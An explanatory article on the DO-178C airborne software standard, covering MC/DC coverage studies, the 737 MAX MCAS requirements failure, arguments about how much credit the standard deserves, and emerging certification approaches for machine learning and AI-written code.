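DO-330 describes how to qualify tools at five levels, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5. A tool that generates flight code can put an error into the aircraft, so for Level A software it needs TQL-1. A coverage tool can only fail to reveal an error, so it normally needs TQL-5, even at Level A. For TQL-5, the developer must state what the tool has to do on the project and show that the tool does it.

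This check matters because tool makers have interpreted the coverage measures differently. *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study* (Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues, 2007) identified ten points that needed clarifying, including how to treat a condition that appears twice. The study also ran a prototype set of tests on three coverage tools and found anomalies in all three.

### The HETE-2 satellite study

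MC/DC has a reputation for being expensive and finding few errors. In a 1999 survey of the aviation software industry, cited by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, more than 75% of respondents called it difficult to achieve and 74% called the cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. Companies rarely publish data from their testing, so outsiders can't easily check such opinions.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) tested the software that points HETE-2, a small scientific satellite, using about 6,000 lines of C. They first tested its functions against the specification, then measured coverage and wrote more tests until they reached MC/DC. The coverage work took about 40% of the total testing time.

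The code that the first tests missed was mostly for handling errors, and some of it was faulty. The program crashed when a new test simulated a bad reading from one of the two magnetometers, which measure the Earth's magnetic field. Another error involved the solar paddles. The programmers had changed the record of whether these were open from a single 0 or 1 to four bits, one for each paddle, but part of the code still checked whether the value was 1. As a result, the software would have used the wrong mass distribution for the satellite after the paddles opened. The functional tests had not revealed this error because it barely affected the satellite's motion. Dupuy and Leveson also found dead code, which the team removed, and safety checks that the specification did not mention.

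The study covers one program, tested on a workstation, although DO-178B would have required testing on the satellite's own processor. It also doesn't show how many errors more functional tests would have found in the same time.

The study provides weaker evidence for MC/DC in particular than for measuring coverage in general. Only 11% of the decisions had more than one condition, so MC/DC took little more work than decision coverage. One problem was found only because of MC/DC, and it would have done no damage. Decision coverage would have found the paddle error too, but Dupuy and Leveson argue that this was luck, because it could have missed the error if the relevant expression had used "and" instead of "or".

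### How splitting an expression weakens MC/DC

A programmer could write the horn logic in two steps without changing what it does:

```
x = A && B;
if (x || C) { sound_horn(); }
```

The code now has two small decisions, and the tests TTF, FTT, TFT and FFF achieve MC/DC for both. But if the programmer types "or" instead of "and" in the first line, all four tests still pass. FTT and TFT would give *x* the wrong value, but the button is also pressed in both, so the horn sounds anyway. These four tests would not achieve MC/DC on the unsplit version, and the coverage tool would report a gap.

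In *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2016) measured this effect on four avionics systems from Rockwell Collins. They prepared two equivalent versions of each system, one with its logic split into simple steps and one with most of the steps combined. A program then generated tests to achieve as much MC/DC as possible on each version. The researchers made hundreds or thousands of copies of each version, put one deliberate error in each copy, and counted how many errors the tests exposed. The table gives median results when the tests checked only the system's outputs.

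| System | Tests, split version | Tests, combined version | Errors found, split | Errors found, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display manager, part 1 | 27 | 450 | 1.5% | 67.8% |
| Display manager, part 2 | 69 | 250 | 85.0% | 88.8% |
| Vertical flight guidance | 68 | 334 | 51.2% | 85.6% |
| Lateral flight guidance | 28 | 63 | 61.0% | 74.9% |

Some of the improvement may come from running more tests. When the tests checked every internal variable as well as the outputs, the split versions did slightly better, but the researchers consider this too expensive for most projects. They recommend measuring MC/DC on the combined version, whichever form the programmers prefer. Otherwise, a developer can avoid much of the testing by splitting expressions and still report full coverage. This can happen unintentionally, because programmers also split expressions to make them readable.

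### Tests generated to reach the target

Software can now generate tests that achieve MC/DC with little human effort. In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats and colleagues compared such tests with the same amount of purely random testing. On the four Rockwell Collins systems, the random tests found more of the deliberately inserted errors when only outputs were checked. They found 93% of the errors in lateral flight guidance, compared with 80% for the MC/DC tests, and 36% compared with 19% in the first part of the display manager.

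The results were the opposite on three systems with a different structure: a model of a space shuttle docking and two parts of a medical infusion pump. Random inputs left much of these programs unexplored. On the docking model, they found only 2% of the errors, while the generated tests found 23%.

The researchers also used coverage to select from existing tests. They generated random tests and kept subsets with the same coverage as the full set. On the avionics systems, these subsets found slightly more errors than random tests of equal size. Selecting tests this way is closer to how DO-178C intends coverage to be used, which is to measure tests written for another reason.

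Observable MC/DC, a stricter measure, partly corrects this weakness by requiring each condition's effect to reach an output that the test checks. Tests generated for it found 90% of the errors in the first part of the display manager, compared with 19% for ordinary MC/DC. DO-178C does not require Observable MC/DC.

Recent work has concentrated on reducing the effort MC/DC takes. *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025) describes masking MC/DC measurement in GCC, a free and widely used compiler. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025) gives a method for finding the smallest set of tests for expressions in which no condition repeats. *EQ-Robin* (2025) generates several such sets, which helps if a real system can't produce some combinations of inputs. A DO-178C developer could use these two test-generation methods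 on the logic in a requirement, but tests generated from the source code would earn no credit.

Rushby argues that MC/DC may serve other purposes besides thorough testing. If tests written from requirements are to exercise every condition in the code, the requirements must have nearly the same branching structure as the code, so MC/DC forces developers to write very detailed requirements. It also exposes code that seems unreachable but might run in circumstances the requirements don't cover. A team that generates its tests from the code gets neither benefit, since the tests will match the code however vague the requirements are. The experiments on generated tests are therefore stronger evidence against generating tests from code than against MC/DC as DO-178C prescribes it. Split expressions are a more serious problem for the standard, because they can keep tests from revealing an error even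 when testers write every test from the requirements.

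## What the safety record shows and why other fields copy the standard

Airborne software has a very good safety record. In 2011, Rushby wrote that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, reported the same for hull losses (accidents that destroy the aircraft), with more than 22,000 certified jets in service. Software has also prevented crashes. Disoriented pilots used to fly working aircraft into the ground, and these accidents caused half of all aviation deaths until ground-proximity warning systems largely eliminated them.

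The record looks worse if software errors include unsafe requirements. Daniels mentions a Lufthansa A320 that overran a runway in Warsaw in 1993, killing two people. The software blocked the spoilers and reverse thrust, which slow the aircraft, until it detected a firm landing. On a wet runway in a crosswind, detection took several seconds too long. The software did what its requirements specified, so Daniels does not count the accident as a software failure.

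### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. On both flights, a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes what Boeing designed MCAS to do. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It activated when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and either of two sensors showed too high an angle. If the pilots raised the nose with their trim switches and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed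 the nose down again after five seconds.

On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the crew fully countered all but the last few activations.

Boeing had classed an uncommanded MCAS activation as a major failure condition, two classes below catastrophic. It based this partly on simulator tests in which engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded, but did not simulate a faulty sensor. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, along with alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing had assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it immediately, but the accident crews did not respond that way.

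A catastrophic classification would have prevented Boeing from letting MCAS depend on one sensor, because no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition. It would also have called for Level A software, but that alone would not have corrected the mistake, because the extra work would have checked the software more thoroughly against the same unsafe requirements.

The FAA asked specialists from NASA and ten aviation authorities, including its own, to review how it had certified the aircraft. Their findings, the JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), show how the safety analysis fell behind the requirements:

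| Requirements | What MCAS did | Safety analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Revision C | Worked only at high speed, as on a military tanker version of the Boeing 767 | Boeing analysed single and multiple failures |
| Revision D | Also worked at low speed, a change Boeing made during flight tests | The reviewers found no documented analysis |
| Revision E | The version in the certified aircraft | The reviewers found no documented analysis |

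According to the NTSB, pilots evaluated the hazards again in a simulator after the low-speed change, and Boeing kept the classification. Boeing also considered repeated activations but concluded that several were no worse than one, because the crew would re-trim the aircraft after each. The JATR team found that Boeing recorded such assumptions on separate coordination sheets, outside its main requirements database, and saw no obvious process for checking that they still held. An engineer following trace links from a changed requirement would therefore not have found the assumption that the change had undermined.

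None of these findings concerns a coding error. In its review of the aircraft's return to service, the FAA (2022) lists the use of a single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of stabiliser movement among its safety issues, all of which are matters of design. In a mailing-list discussion, *Correctness by Construction* (2020), Daniels concluded that there was no evidence that the MCAS software had failed to meet its requirements. Daniels also grouped the MAX crashes with the Warsaw overrun as fatal accidents caused by correctly implemented but unsafe requirements.

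The claim made in 2011 and 2014 therefore supports confidence only that software developed under DO-178B or DO-178C will do what its requirements specify. That is not enough to ensure safety, since 346 people died on aircraft whose software apparently met its requirements.

### The argument from correctness to safety

Holloway and Graydon point out that correct software is not always safe. In their reconstruction of DO-178C, the inference from correctness to safety depends on the assumption that the system requirements are valid. That assumption was false for the 737 MAX, so even perfect evidence that the software met its requirements could not have shown that it was safe.

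The argument also depends on safety engineers assigning the right level. If they assign Level D to software that could cause a catastrophe, developers are more likely to miss a critical error. Holloway and Graydon wonder whether safety assessment and software development can remain separate as aircraft rely on software for more functions.

Holloway and Graydon also looked for the reasons behind individual objectives and often found none in DO-178C or its companion documents. Committee members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they disagreed about why, and even more about which objectives should apply at each level. At Level C, for example, developers must show that high-level requirements are verifiable, but at Level D they don't have to. Holloway and Graydon could not say in general whether the Level D evidence is enough without this check, because that depends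 on the project.

This makes the standard hard to improve. An applicant who proposes a substitute for an objective has to show that it serves the same purpose, which is difficult if nobody has written the purpose down. Daniels worries that the industry could unknowingly drop something essential if it removes objectives to save money.

### How much credit DO-178C deserves

A good safety record among aircraft that use DO-178C does not show that the standard caused it. In 2014, Daniels knew of no public data on how many defects remain in Level A software, or on whether software developed to the stricter levels has fewer remaining defects than software developed to the others.

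The closest evidence he cites is Andy German's 2003 article on software for the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft. German reported that static analysis, which examines code without running it, found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B software. The programming language did seem to matter. C had consistently high rates, while SPARK had the lowest, at one anomaly per 250 lines.

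The result is weaker evidence against the levels than it may seem. Under DO-178B, Level A had only one more objective than Level B, along with more independent checking, so the two should produce similar code. An anomaly is also not necessarily an error that could affect a flight. Comparing Levels A and D would be more informative. Daniels proposed doing this by having one team verify an existing open-source program to Level D while another verified it to Level C and then did the extra work for B and A. The researchers would compare the defects found with the effort spent.

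Rushby approaches the question through probability. He calls software perfect if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it operates. This is stricter than correctness, because it depends on what the requirements should have been. MCAS was apparently correct, but it was not perfect. Since perfect software never fails,

chance of failure = chance that the software is imperfect × chance that imperfect software fails.

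Nuclear regulators assume that software is imperfect and rely on random testing to show that it seldom fails. Rushby interprets aircraft certification as based on the assumption that imperfect software will certainly fail. To achieve a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, DO-178C would then have to reduce the chance that a program is imperfect to one in a billion.

Rushby doubts that it does. By 2011, software had contributed to several incidents and to one accident with serious injuries, and the programs involved had flown far fewer than 10⁹ hours. He therefore puts the failure rate of recent software at around 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. Manufacturers also test complete systems and aircraft extensively, which he thinks could plausibly show that imperfect software has less than a 10⁻³ chance of failing. Dividing one figure by the other gives

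10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴.

On these figures, about one Level A program in 10,000 is imperfect, which is 100,000 times as many as one in a billion. The calculation is rough, and Rushby admits that it glosses over the difference between failures per hour and failures per use. It still shows that the more other testing achieves, the less of the safety record has to be credited to DO-178C. If other testing made the chance that imperfect software fails 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻³, the same failure rate would imply that one program in 1,000 is imperfect.

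Rushby's later talk *Explaining Software Certification* argues that modest confidence might be enough. If only one Level A program in 100 were imperfect, any given program would have at least a 99% chance of causing no catastrophic failure in the life of the fleet. For the remaining 1%, he relies on gradual exposure. Only about ten aircraft fly in the first six months, flight tests justify that much exposure, and each period without failure justifies the next. His sample figures don't quite support this, because he allows imperfect software to fail once in 1,000 flights. The first six months would include about 10,000 flights, so such software would fail about ten times. The tests would need to show a much lower rate.

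Rushby also suggests explanations that have little to do with the content of the standard. Investigators study every accident and incident, and aircraft change slowly enough for the rules to keep up. Few companies develop aircraft systems, and most have long experience and a strong safety culture. Aircraft manufacturers work closely with their suppliers, and specialists approved by the regulator check the work throughout development. Daniels adds that pilots may have compensated for faulty automation more often than people realise, as they did in the 2005 Boeing 777 upset.

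The 737 MAX suggests that oversight and experience matter. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had two technical staff for each aircraft programme, according to the JATR team, and the agency knew too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. A field that adopts DO-178C's objectives without aviation's oversight and experience can't assume it will get the same results.

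### What other fields have borrowed

The developers of SQLite, a database engine built into most phones and web browsers, say DO-178B inspired their quality plan. They left out much of the documentation it calls for and kept the parts they believed improved quality. Their tests achieve 100% MC/DC, the coverage measure for Level A, and contain hundreds of times as much code as the engine.

SQLite's developers say that MC/DC discourages programmers from adding checks for conditions that should never occur, because no test can trigger them. Such checks can protect a program from malicious inputs, so the developers also use fuzzing, which runs the program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs.

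IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262, its adaptation for road vehicles, share more with the aviation system as a whole. Both grade the required work by risk, and both highly recommend MC/DC at their strictest level. They differ from DO-178C in that they include hazard analysis, which aviation leaves to separate documents, and recommend particular techniques where DO-178C lists objectives. IEC 61508 also links its levels to target failure rates.

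Holloway and Graydon warn that DO-178C alone would be a poor choice for fields where software developers write their own requirements. SQLite's developers do this, so their tests can show that the database behaves as they intended but not that it is safe in, say, a medical device. The car industry has a better basis for safety claims because ISO 26262 includes the hazard analysis.

Some researchers also present aviation as a model for AI. Buhl, Sett and colleagues, in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), cite aviation and nuclear power as industries that already use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They propose that AI developers write them too.

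However, Rushby uses aircraft software as his main example of the alternative to safety cases, in which a standard lists the evidence and nobody has to write out the argument. He thinks a fixed list suits aircraft because they are all fundamentally similar and change slowly, neither of which is true of AI systems. A safety case can fit an unusual system better, but it can also be wrong in ways that a standard might have prevented. Rushby cites a review of the 2006 crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The review found that the aircraft's safety case was worthless.

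### Why a trained neural network does not fit

A neural network learns its behaviour from examples. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, until its outputs are accurate enough. Suppose a network examines camera images and reports whether a runway is clear. The main part of its program might look like this:

```
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    sum = bias[i];
    for (j = 0; j < m; j++) {
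        sum = sum + weight[i][j] * input[j];
    }
    if (sum < 0) { sum = 0; }
    output[i] = sum;
}
```

A programmer can write low-level requirements for this code, trace every line to them and test it. But the code would be the same for a network that recognises cats. The weights make it a runway detector, and no requirement specifies their individual values. An engineer who finds that `weight[12][40]` is 0.37 can't trace the number to a requirement or tell whether 0.38 would be an error.

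Structural coverage doesn't help either. A single image will probably make some sums negative and others positive, so the `if` condition will be true at times and false at others, and the loops will run and finish. One image can therefore achieve full MC/DC on this code, even if the network fails to detect an aircraft on the runway in fog. Missing behaviour in ordinary software often shows up as an untested branch, but this network's correct and incorrect answers come from the same lines of code.

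DO-178C has objectives for parameter data, and a developer could try to treat the weights as parameter data. The developer would then have to show that the values are correct, but there are still no requirements to check them against.

The SAE International and EUROCAE committee writing a machine learning standard identifies the same gap in its slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Existing standards assume that people design software for other people to understand and that its source code traces to functional requirements. People cannot directly understand a trained model's design, and its details do not trace directly to what the system needs to do.

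### What standards bodies and regulators propose

The committee, known as G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE, is writing ARP6983/ED-324 to fill this gap. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard of its kind. The August 2025 draft groups a model and the data processing it needs into a "machine learning constituent", which developers assess as one unit. System requirements specify its performance and the quality of its data. Existing standards still apply to the rest of the system.

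The first edition covers only supervised learning, in which people provide the correct answer for each training example, and only models that do not continue to learn in service. Developers can't use it above Level C.

This limit makes sense given the evidence developers can produce. The slides describe machine learning safety in terms of performance thresholds and acceptable errors, which means measuring how often a model is right. DO-178C testing instead checks whether a program meets each requirement. Measuring very low failure rates is impractical. Rushby estimates that random testing can demonstrate a failure probability of about 10⁻³, or perhaps 10⁻⁴, and cites a calculation that demonstrating 10⁻⁹ would take 114,000 years of testing.

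The committee originally aimed to publish in June 2026. In late 2026, EUROCAE's WG-114 page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Supporting information, guidance on use cases and a study of reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) should follow by the end of June 2027.

EASA has developed its own approach, called learning assurance. Its W-shaped process extends the usual sequence of design and verification to cover the training data, the training process and the finished model (EASA, 2021). In 2026 the agency proposed a third issue of its AI concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations where no human user may be present. It accepted comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The agency has also begun to write rules. Its first proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, according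 to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

The FAA intends to use existing regulations for AI as far as possible. Its 2024 roadmap, as summarised in its slides (FAA, 2024), distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing. Engineers can at least test a learned model knowing that the same model will fly. However, the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page states that assuring machine learning systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* reports that the FAA prefers to develop its approach gradually from specific uses.

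### Code written by an AI model

An AI model that writes ordinary source code presents a different problem, because the model itself does not run on the aircraft. If a developer uses one to write the counter for the cabin altitude warning, the result is a few lines of C. A reviewer can compare them with the low-level requirement, and testers can run the same tests as before. If the code used `>=` instead of `>`, the test at exactly 10,000 feet would still catch the error.

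The developer would need to qualify the model as a tool only if it wanted to skip some of that verification. For Level A software, this would mean meeting Tool Qualification Level 1 (TQL-1), which would be very difficult.

Independence needs more care when the same model writes both the code and the test, because it could misread a requirement the same way twice, and the test would pass. A second model may not solve this if both learned from similar data and tend to make the same mistakes. A person who writes the expected results from the requirement, without looking at the code, still provides the protection independence is meant to give.
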